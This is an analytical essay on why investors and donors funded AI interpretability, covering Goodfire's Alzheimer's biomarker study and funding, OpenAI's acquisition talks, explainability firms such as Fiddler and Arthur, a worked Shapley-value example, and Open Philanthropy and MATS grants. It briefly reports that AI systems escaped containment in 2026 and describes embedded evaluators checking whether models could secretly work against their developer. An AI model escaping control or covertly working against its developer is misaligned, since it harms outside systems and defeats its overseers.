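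Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how its researchers identified the information a model used to diagnose the disease. Probes showed that the model's last layer encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but a model can encode information without using it. The researchers trained a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder, a type they had also used on Evo 2, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so the signal was new only for Alzheimer's.

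They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the data. A simple statistical model combined these 11 into a score. The training data came from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and the test data came from 25 people in a separate study.

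In the test group, the score had a 78 per cent chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 56 to 95 per cent, so the true figure could be close to guessing or close to perfect. The group had only 25 people, so one person could change the result considerably. If 12 were patients, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the result by about 8 percentage points.

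A score based on methylation alone reached 55 per cent, which Goodfire offers as evidence that length is the better signal. But the interval for that score ran from 29 to 79 per cent and overlapped heavily with the interval for length, so the comparison is only suggestive. Combining length, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the result to 84 per cent. The combined score did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire took this as a sign that the score might distinguish the two diseases, but a score can also fail on new data because another laboratory collected the samples differently.

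The researchers admit that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. They call the work an early proof of concept, but the press release a week later described it as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a model of this type. Goodfire had shown that an autoencoder can pick a promising hypothesis out of thousands, and a drug company may well pay for that even if many of the hypotheses turn out to be wrong.

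### What the new investors wanted

In the press release, Yan-David Erlich, a partner at B Capital, explained why the firm invested. He had been an executive at Weights & Biases, whose software helps engineers track model training. He said he had watched thousands of teams record what their models did but could not understand why the models did it. He wanted Goodfire to make models safer and more useful, and to extract the knowledge they contain.

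Erlich joined B Capital in January 2025 to help lead its AI investments, according to B Capital (2025), and the firm first bought Goodfire shares that April. His experience at Weights & Biases therefore came before both results in the announcement. The results may have helped to justify the higher price, but he already had reason to believe in the market. Their publication can't have prompted the deal, because Goodfire posted the Alzheimer's work only on 28 January and the hallucination paper came out after the announcement. Any influence must have come from private briefings.

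Randy Glein, Kevin Tu and Maxim Sirenko of DFJ Growth, a new investor, published a longer explanation. They wrote that they had been looking for a solution to the opacity of AI models, which they saw as an obstacle to wider use. They compared the field with biology, which became more like engineering once scientists could edit DNA as well as read it. As evidence, they cited the Alzheimer's work and "highly targeted" tuning of models in financial services, but they named no client and gave no figures for the tuning.

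They also listed the researchers who had joined Goodfire, starting with Tom McGrath, Lee Sharkey and Nick Cammarata, and named Apollo Research, which safety donors had largely funded, among the places the staff came from. Menlo had named the same three people in 2025. Work-Bench, an earlier investor, gave a more personal reason in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability*, writing that it had known Eric Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company.

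Lightspeed's argument in 2024 depended on research the major labs had recently published. By 2026, investors no longer gave that work as a reason to invest. In the press release, Goodfire contrasted itself with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calling itself one of the "neolabs" pursuing research that larger companies neglect. Investors were backing other neolabs too, and some of Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation may reflect enthusiasm for neolabs in general.

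### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from several leading companies escaped the environments meant to contain them and disrupted outside systems. OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information, while Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. They explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the valuation B Capital and the other investors had given it in February. The story became public on 16 November, when Yicai published a brief Chinese news item about it, *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026).

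Little is known about why no purchase followed. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. That could mean more valuable to AI safety, since an independent company can work with several labs, or to shareholders who expected a higher price later. The figure shows what OpenAI was willing to consider, but it is weaker evidence than a signed offer.

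The breaches better explain why OpenAI wanted help that summer than why it approached Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on the Circuits project, published a post rejecting the usual reading of one of the project's examples, a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s interview with him, reports his new view that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. If many neurons have a single function like this, researchers may be able to interpret a model without first training a dictionary for it.

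Goodfire followed this with evidence from language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises one of Goodfire's experiments, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. That suggests that only a few neurons matter at any one time, though it doesn't show that a person can understand them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. According to the summary of Cammarata's interview, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

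The dispute matters more for judging Altman's interest than for explaining it. A company that urgently needs to know why its AI misbehaves has reason to listen to someone who thinks the problem is easier than others supposed. The same need is a reason to discount the company's enthusiasm.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On the day the talks were reported, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would assess its models from within the company. OpenAI gives each organisation access to some of what its own researchers use, depending on the task. This can include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

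Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to examine the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main task, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

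Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI improve its models, whereas an assessor's is to tell outsiders whether a model is safe. The arrangement is therefore better evidence of demand for Goodfire's product than an ordinary audit would be, although OpenAI hasn't said how much, if anything, it is paying.

Goodfire had recently shown how it might help. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models' training data, describes how Goodfire studied a stage of training in which the model Olmo 3 learned from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage had improved Olmo overall but made it more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer complied with such a request, then tested changes to the data. It also found an effect that few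 people would have thought to look for: Olmo had become more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2 had published everything Goodfire needed for this work, but OpenAI publishes far less, so Goodfire could do comparable work on OpenAI's models only from inside the company.

Goodfire had built its business on open models but now had access to OpenAI's private ones. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was one of Goodfire's investors. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include a section on conflicts of interest.

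The incidents led to this arrangement partly through public pressure. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* says OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies that September in response to fears among employees and others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught some of the recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. That argument fits Goodfire's assignment to watch training runs.

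Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leading AI companies promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman made his promise on 12 September, after Anthropic had made one, so rivalry and reputation also had some influence. Mowshowitz welcomes the November arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

None of this can explain the Series B, which closed months before the breaches. The investors paid for Goodfire's results, its staff and a market that Erlich thought he had already seen. OpenAI had a more immediate need than anyone described earlier who had paid for this work, and it would probably have looked for outside help regardless of who had funded the field's early years. It found that help at Goodfire, whose best-known researchers had learned their trade at OpenAI, at DeepMind and, in Sharkey's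 case, partly on donors' money.

Donors' influence also shows in one of Goodfire's methods. SiliconANGLE's article on the Series B describes SPD, a way of finding which components of a model matter by removing them and checking whether the output changes. SPD grew out of work that Sharkey and his colleagues began at Apollo on splitting up a model's weights.

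## Companies that sold explanations of AI without the dictionary-learning lineage

Businesses could buy explanations of AI before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Venture firms backed the companies that sold these explanations, and from late 2023 they also backed start-ups that promised to look inside language models using methods other than Anthropic's. These companies help show how much of the interest in Goodfire would have existed without the labs' results.

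### Fiddler and Arthur

Krishna Gade was an engineering manager at Facebook, where he helped build tools that showed why the News Feed recommended a post or advertisement. He then founded Fiddler to sell similar tools to other companies. Vanian (2021), in *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, reports that Fiddler raised $32 million in June 2021, in a round led by Insight Partners. That brought its total funding to $47 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Insight Partners and Amazon back $32M round for explainable AI startup Fiddler* (2021).

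Lightspeed was already a shareholder in Fiddler when it took part in the company's Series B round, as Insight Partners' *Fiddler Raises $32 Million in Series B Funding* (2021) shows. So when Lightspeed predicted in 2024 that governments would require explanations of AI, it had for more than three years owned part of a company that sold them.

Arthur, a New York company, raised $15 million in 2020 and another $42 million in September 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications' accuracy* (2022). The $57 million total equals what Goodfire raised in its first two rounds. In *Raises $42 Million Series B to Make AI Work for Everyone* (2022), the venture firm Homebrew wrote that Arthur had buyers because AI was helping to decide who got a mortgage and what people paid for life insurance, and companies wanted those decisions to be explainable and fair.

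These totals overstate the demand for explanations, because both companies also sold monitoring. Arthur's software warns a customer when a model's accuracy falls, for example because its input data no longer resemble its training data. A business can want that warning without caring how the model works.

### Rules that created buyers

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to document each model and have it tested by people who hadn't built it. That is harder with a machine-learning model than with a short formula.

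American law also entitles rejected loan applicants to specific reasons, such as too little income. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving the reasons. A lender that wants to use machine learning therefore needs some way to rank the reasons for each refusal.

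Since 2018, European data protection law has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down because of an automated credit check. The court held that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but that giving her a formula would not. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including some that assess creditworthiness. The Act came into force only in August 2024, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, so investors in Fiddler and Arthur could anticipate it.

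The number of sales these rules produced is harder to establish. FinRegLab, a research group that studies technology in finance, lists an interview in which Arthur's chief executive, Adam Wenchel, discusses the effect of regulation on credit models and the need for explainability. That suggests Arthur saw lenders with these legal duties as part of its market, but it doesn't show how much those lenders spent.

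### Shapley values for a refused loan

In Vanian's example, Fiddler's tool varies an applicant's salary and other financial details and records how the predicted risk of default changes. If two details affect each other, the tool needs a rule for dividing the change in risk between them.

A common rule comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members in 1953. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published a version for machine learning, called SHAP, in 2017, and it became very popular. Fiddler researchers Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly wrote a paper on the method in 2019.

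Suppose a model estimates a 10 per cent risk of default for an average applicant and 40 per cent for an applicant with a low income and large debts, and the lender refuses the second applicant a loan. To divide the extra 30 points between income and debts, the method replaces the applicant's figures with average ones and runs the model again.

| Figures given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
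| Average income, average debts | 10% |
| Applicant's income, average debts | 20% |
| Average income, applicant's debts | 16% |
| Applicant's income, applicant's debts | 40% |

Entering the applicant's income first raises the risk by 10 points, from 10 to 20. Entering it after the debts raises the risk by 24 points, from 16 to 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

income: (10 + 24) / 2 = 17

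debts: (6 + 20) / 2 = 13

The two values add up to 30, so they account for the whole difference. With more inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = the average, over all possible orders, of v(S and i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of inputs entered before i, and v is the model's prediction when the listed inputs take the applicant's values and the rest take average values.

The lender can now put income first in its letter and debts second, but the applicant could easily misread the numbers. Income's share is 17 points, while raising the income to the average would cut the risk by 24 points, from 40 to 16. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that attribution methods don't necessarily measure the effect of a change people care about.

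The calculation uses only the model's four predictions, so two models that work completely differently get the same explanation if they make the same four predictions. A model that adds numbers by carrying the one would get the same Shapley values as a model that adds them Claude's way, if both always gave the right answer.

Text poses further problems. Testing every combination of inputs takes four runs of the model for two inputs and about a million for 20, since each extra input doubles the number. For a prompt of several hundred tokens, software can only try a sample of the combinations. There is also no average word to substitute for a missing one. Removing words can leave a sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, and its output may then reveal little about how it handles normal sentences.

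For a credit model with a few dozen inputs, a lender may still need only a ranking of reasons. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending altogether. His claim is more convincing for language models than for the older models these tools were built to explain.

### Martian, November 2023

Before Goodfire existed, Martian claimed to be selling mechanistic interpretability. It announced a $9 million seed round on 15 November 2023, from investors including NEA and General Catalyst. Prosus, another investor, published the announcement as *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023), which calls Martian's system "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability".

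Martian's product was a router, which sends each request to whichever language model should answer it best for the money. The router has to predict how a model will perform without running it. Martian said it did this by "model mapping", or converting a model into a simpler form, such as a program that people can read. The founders, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, had researched language models at the University of Pennsylvania since 2020. They demonstrated a router in March 2023, months before the two papers that made sparse autoencoders work on language models, so those papers can't have prompted the product.

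A router can save money without any interpretability. According to Prosus, GPT-4 costs 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If 80 of every 100 requests are easy enough for the cheaper model, sending them there instead of to GPT-4 cuts the bill by 77 per cent. A router could learn which requests are easy from records of how each model did on similar ones.

That saving seems to have attracted the investors. In the announcement, the partners from NEA, Prosus and General Catalyst talked about cost and the difficulty of choosing a model, and none of them cited understanding a model's internals as a reason for investing. The Information also described Martian as one of several companies helping customers avoid paying for a more expensive model than they needed.

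Martian's founders cared about how models work internally. They told Cerebral Valley in early 2024 that understanding models would either make dangerous AI safe or remove unjustified fear of safe AI. They thought the big labs would neglect this work because labs earn money from more capable models, whereas a router improves as its makers understand models better. They said, "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this." But by the end of July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released large sets of features for their models.

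Martian later offered $1 million in prizes and grants for interpretability research on models that write code. *Martian Interpretability Challenge* openly discusses the field's failures, including Google DeepMind's finding that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders. In it, Martian thanks Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder work, for comments. Although Martian had started outside the dictionary-learning lineage, by then it was in close contact with the people who had built that lineage.

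### Guide Labs, November 2024

Guide Labs wants to build models that are interpretable from the start, so that they don't have to be reverse-engineered later. Y Combinator, which backed the company, published the launch notice *Guide Labs* (2024) on 27 March 2024, eight weeks before Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Guide Labs* describes models that explain their answers to experts in medicine, lending and drug discovery. The founders therefore saw a business in interpretability before Anthropic published its results. Their investors may have read Anthropic's paper before the funding was announced, since Guide Labs dates that announcement to 17 November.

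In that announcement, Guide Labs reported a $9.3 million seed round led by Initialized Capital. It attributed growing demand for its models to businesses rushing to use AI and governments trying to regulate it. Like Anthropic, it warned against trusting a model's own explanations.

Guide Labs uses a concept bottleneck, an older idea that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues had published under that name in 2020. Just before choosing its next words, the model has to express its activations as a sum:

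x = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + c₃k₃ + … + r

Each k is the direction of a concept, each c is that concept's strength, and r is a remainder that no concept covers. The sum resembles a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but a sparse autoencoder approximates a model that has already been trained, whereas this model is trained to use the sum itself. The final step is linear, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If "aspirin" scores 10, for example, 5 might come from a concept for pain relief, 3 from one for pharmacies and 2 from the remainder. Removing the pain relief concept would then lower the score to exactly 5.

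Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the resulting model, which has about 33,000 concepts that the company defined in advance and about 100,000 that the model learned on its own. On text held back from training, the concepts supplied over 84 per cent of the contributions to its predictions. Nobody has to guess labels for the predefined concepts afterwards, but people still have to work out what the others mean. The exact accounting of each concept's contribution also covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed that pain relief was relevant.

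Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, report that despite this structure, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average test scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It is less certain that customers can use the concepts to fix mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and a conventional model, and concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors even when the internal representations were nearly perfect.

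Guide Labs co-founder Julius Adebayo received funding from a safety donor as a doctoral student. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists him among eight doctoral students who were to receive about $2.3 million over five years, or roughly $290,000 each. The donor chose people interested in the long-term effects of AI and left them free to choose their research. Adebayo had already studied bias and interpretability for his master's degrees at MIT, so the fellowship supported an existing interest. Another student in the same group, Aidan Gomez, went on to co-found Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Because the fellowship helped to train founders of two very different companies, its funding is weak evidence of what led to either.

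### CTGT, February 2025

Cyril Gorlla and Trevor Tuttle founded CTGT on the basis of research at the University of California, San Diego, where Gorlla had worked with Mikhail Belkin on recursive feature machines. These systems make predictions, measure how strongly each input affects those predictions on average, and give the more influential inputs more weight in the next round. Belkin's group had argued that neural networks learn features in a similar way.

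Gorlla told Malik in *CTGT's Cyril Gorlla is Opening the "Black Box" for Enterprises* that this theory let CTGT study a model without training other models to approximate it. He objected to how much computing Anthropic's approach required, which Anthropic's own researchers had acknowledged, and dismissed SHAP as an approximation. He said CTGT was working with three of the ten largest American companies, which he didn't name, and that in one case it had traced bias in a face-recognition system to hair and clothing.

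Gradient, Google's fund for young AI companies, led CTGT's $7.2 million seed round and explained why on 20 February 2025. Much of *Our Investment in CTGT* (2025) covers the history of interpretability. It credits *Towards Monosemanticity* with finding features in small models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up the approach within a year, and mentions Golden Gate Claude. It concludes that the potential to improve businesses' AI systems "was clear". CTGT's founder rejected dictionary learning, but Gradient gave the method's success as a reason to fund the company.

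This is more explicit evidence of the labs' influence than Lightspeed's announcement, which named no lab or paper. But Gradient also had commercial reasons, citing surveys in which 71 per cent of senior IT leaders worried about the safety of generative AI and 63 per cent of executives named computing costs as a top concern. CTGT emphasises the cost of computing in its press release on Venture Capital Access Online, while Deepwater, another investor, emphasises explainability.

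In describing his education, Gorlla mentioned a full university scholarship but no safety donor. CTGT is therefore probably independent of safety funding, though he might not have mentioned a donor in an interview about the company's products.

### Demand or an investment boom?

| Company | Round | Amount | What it sold | Link to safety-funded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | June 2021 | $32 million | Monitoring and explanations from changed inputs | None known |
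| Arthur | September 2022 | $42 million | Monitoring and explanations | None known |
| Martian | November 2023 | $9 million | Routing between models | None known at the time |
| Guide Labs | November 2024 | $9.3 million | Models with built-in concepts | A founder's doctoral fellowship |
| CTGT | February 2025 | $7.2 million | Tools to find and correct models' errors | None known, but its lead investor cited Anthropic's research |

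By September 2022, Fiddler and Arthur had raised $104 million between them. Banks had been under pressure to test their models for more than a decade, and 2021 had been a record year for venture capital. Yet hardly any of that capital went to companies selling mechanistic interpretability. Conjecture, which had private investors, did such research in 2022 but wasn't selling the results to banks. Demand for explanations and plentiful capital were therefore not enough to attract investment in mechanistic interpretability.

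It is not entirely clear what the market for AI explanations had been missing. Regulated buyers mostly had scoring models, for which Shapley values were often good enough, so they had little reason to want anything deeper. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, businesses began to adopt models that the older tools explained badly, and less than a year later sparse autoencoders started to work on language models. Martian and Guide Labs both launched publicly before Anthropic's May 2024 paper, which suggests that the spread of language models was enough to inspire some companies. Gradient's reasons for investing suggest that the labs' results then made investors more willing to fund such companies.

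Interpretability start-ups may instead have raised money because almost every kind of AI start-up did. Crunchbase, which tracks venture funding, counted more than $100 billion of investment in AI companies in 2024, over 80 per cent more than in 2023. Goodfire's seed round was less than 0.01 per cent of that. Investors with so much to spend on AI could afford a few small bets on interpretability even if it didn't impress them much.

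There were so few interpretability companies that a single deal can change whether their funding appears to have grown faster than funding for AI as a whole. Martian raised $9 million in 2023, while Goodfire and Guide Labs raised $16.3 million in 2024, an increase of 81 per cent, which is almost the same as for AI as a whole. Adding the $8 million that Khosla Ventures put into Tilde, probably in 2024, raises the increase to 170 per cent. If Martian is excluded because its investors wanted a router, there is no 2023 funding to compare with.

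The boom explains the seed rounds better than it explains Goodfire's later ones. Fiddler was also an AI company, with an established product that addressed many of the same worries. It raised $18.6 million at the end of 2024, for a total of $68.6 million, according to The American Bazaar. Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C* (2026) reports another $30 million in January 2026, by which time Fiddler was promoting itself as a way to control AI agents. Fiddler had then raised about $99 million, in rounds going back to before 2021. Goodfire raised $207 million in less than 18 months, so its investors must have been responding to more than a general need for explanations. They may have been attracted by its method, its team, or just the fashion for research start-ups that hoped to become the next Anthropic.

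Investors have also continued to back other ways of looking inside models. In September 2026 Resect AI, based in Washougal, Washington, announced $25 million in funding for technology that, according to GeekWire, monitors a language model's internals and intervenes before it makes something up. Its chief executive, Kevin Owens, told SiliconANGLE that labels such as "use at your own risk" were incompatible with proper governance or compliance. Fiddler's customers would have recognised that argument in 2021, but Fiddler had addressed it by testing models from the outside.

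## How much credit philanthropy can claim

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to reverse-engineer neural networks. Chris Olah, who wrote this part of the call (Bergal and Beckstead 2021, *Interpretability*), thought that fully understanding one modern network "might make society much more willing to invest" in such work. Nobody has reached that goal, but by the end of August 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published large sets of features, and venture firms had bought shares in Goodfire. Donors deserve some of the credit if they paid for people or results that these companies needed and would not otherwise have had as soon.

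### The argument for the donors

Companies have good reason to fix faults their customers notice. In the call, Olah distinguished these from faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as a model behaving well during training and pursuing other goals afterwards. Customers can't complain about a fault they have never seen, so companies may spend too little looking for it. Donors who worry about such faults would then have to pay for the early research until it worked well enough for companies to take it over.

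Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published just before the charity dropped the name Open Philanthropy, makes a large part of this argument for AI safety in general. The successes it lists include grants that helped researchers move into the field, and the training programme MATS, whose graduates work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* adds that its fellows helped to develop sparse autoencoders for interpretability. Together, these claims make a strong case that donors trained people before companies would, that the trainees helped to get a new method working, and that companies then hired the trainees and spent far more on the method.

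Both organisations had a reason to promote themselves, since Coefficient Giving was looking for more donors and MATS for applicants. But Coefficient Giving didn't list interpretability as a success in its own right. Its example of a project that moved from donor to investor funding is Theorem, a research non-profit turned start-up that develops ways to prove AI-written code is correct. Coefficient Giving also admitted that it had been slow to see how much more useful technical safety research was becoming, and that it was "playing catch-up" in 2025.

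### Where Open Philanthropy's grants went

In the 2021 call, Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years to anyone with a suitable project, including people in industry. Olah explained that even the best-understood network at the time, the image classifier Inception v1, was only about 30 per cent reverse-engineered, counting by neurons. He asked for ways to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. He suggested that a network with such neurons might be like a larger one folded over on itself, and asked whether researchers could "unfold" it. Sparse autoencoders did something close to this on language models two years later.

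The call therefore identified the right problem early. But Olah already worked at Anthropic, whose shareholders were paying him and his colleagues to study it. A company's researcher was advising a charity on what to fund, so it is hard to credit the charity with the idea.

The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy originally reported their total as $14,459,002 in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* and later revised it to $15,700,072. The total also covered other subjects, such as making AI truthful and improving human feedback. The table lists the interpretability researchers who received part of the money, along with some later grants.

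| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | David Bau (Northeastern University), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford) and Roger Grosse (Toronto) | Part of $15,700,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Northeastern, for Bau's research on language models | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | FAR.AI, for a project led by Alex Tamkin | $100,000 | Longterm Wiki |
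| September 2023 | Northeastern, for Sam Marks to work in Bau's laboratory | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | Northeastern, for Bau's research on language models | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | Stanford, for Christopher Potts's research | $743,500 | Longterm Wiki |

Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to Harvard for research by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. It gave $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger, partly to write free course materials and mentor newcomers. Longterm Wiki records $230,000 for Leap Labs. Excluding the shared April 2022 sum, these eight grants total about $4.6 million, of which Bau's laboratory received about $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy also gave Apollo Research about $3.7 million, but Apollo's work went well beyond interpretability.

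Most of this money went to researchers with other questions. Wattenberg and Viégas, for example, wanted to know whether language models form an internal picture of the person using them. Potts and Geiger had helped write AxBench, the January 2025 benchmark in which simple prompts easily beat steering with sparse autoencoders, and Potts received his grant three months later. The charity was supporting interpretability broadly, including people who had shown the weaknesses of the method Goodfire was selling.

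The 2025 call was much larger. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The call covered 21 research areas and was open until 15 April 2025, two days before Goodfire announced its Series A. These grants came too late to have led to the labs' 2024 projects or either of Goodfire's first two rounds.

### MATS and ARENA

MATS matches people who are new to AI safety with experienced researchers, who supervise their projects. The main programme now lasts 12 weeks. Each fellow receives $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week of computing, and 631 people have taken part since late 2021. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its growth:

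| Date | What the money supported | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | $3,585,268 | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $1,669,782 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | The programme, including its fifth cohort | $3,373,999 | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy |
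| May 2024 | The programme | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |

The total is about $12.2 million, most of which came before Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. MATS also taught subjects other than interpretability. According to MATS's review of summer 2023, its fourth cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, so Open Philanthropy paid about $28,000 per scholar.

One product of that summer was *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of a single attention head in GPT-2 small. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier words. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. In response to that prediction, the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

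To check how much of the head's behaviour this explained, the researchers removed everything else it did. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, and compared this with the movement when they removed the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − (movement with only copy suppression left) / (movement with the whole effect removed)

The answer was 76.9 per cent. In other words, with copy suppression left in place, the predictions moved only 23.1 per cent as far.

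The paper doesn't use sparse autoencoders, but its five authors went on to work for most of the organisations discussed here. Callum McDougall joined Anthropic's interpretability team, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind, Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, and Cody Rushing worked with the non-profit Redwood Research. MATS provided funding and mentorship for the paper, but it can't be credited with all these careers. Nanda already worked at Google DeepMind when the paper appeared, and McGrath had done part of his work on it there, so both brought company experience into the programme.

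McDougall also founded ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for technical safety research. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* shows an Open Philanthropy grant of £845,790, about $1 million, in January 2025, and mentions earlier support in July 2024. Both grants came after Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers, so they can't help explain those papers, though ARENA may have supplied staff to companies later.

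### Trainees among the labs' authors

Scaling Monosemanticity had 26 authors, and at least three had earlier received support from MATS or Open Philanthropy. MATS lists Hoagy Cunningham as its fellow on his 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, and McDougall had worked on the copy suppression study. Alex Tamkin held an Open Philanthropy fellowship and led the project to design a more interpretable kind of network that the $100,000 grant to FAR.AI funded.

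A fourth author, Monte MacDiarmid, probably belongs on the list, because Open Philanthropy's original notice of its April 2022 grants includes a "Monte MacDiarmind", almost certainly a misspelling. Templeton and colleagues marked two people as core contributors, and none of the four was among them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had nine authors, none with a known link of this kind. Gemma Scope's technical report had ten, including Conmy. Across the three papers, that makes four or five of 45 authors, or about a tenth. The true number may be higher, since researchers don't always mention small grants from early in their careers.

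Goodfire's three founders had built their careers at companies. McGrath contributed to a MATS-funded paper, but only after years at DeepMind. Among the better-known early staff, Lee Sharkey had depended most on donors, through his time at Apollo Research. MATS says that some of its alumni have since joined Goodfire.

The grants mattered much more for some of these people than for others, which a head count doesn't show. Cunningham's case is the best evidence that the donors deserve credit. MATS supported him while he helped make sparse autoencoders work on language models, and Anthropic then employed him on a much larger version of the same project. McDougall writes that he spent only about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to Google DeepMind.

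The labs could also learn from grant-funded work without hiring anyone. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn and Leo Gao for comments on earlier versions of their paper. Jermyn co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 paper, and Gao led OpenAI's.

### Work that companies and universities paid for

Company salaries supported Olah's most important early work. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability and recalls meeting him in 2015, when Olah worked at Google. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, praises a group that took advanced AI seriously long before most experts did. Their concern about safety may well have led Olah to his subject, but that would show the influence of a movement's ideas, which a donor can't claim as a result of its grants.

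Companies also trained some of the people who later taught at MATS. Nanda told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that he had worked with Olah at Anthropic before leaving to do independent research and write materials for newcomers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was another MATS mentor. Donors can still fairly claim some credit for spreading the companies' knowledge, even if the companies produced it. A company trains only the people it hires, while a programme like MATS lets the company's researchers teach many more. In the summer of 2023, each MATS mentor had four scholars on average.

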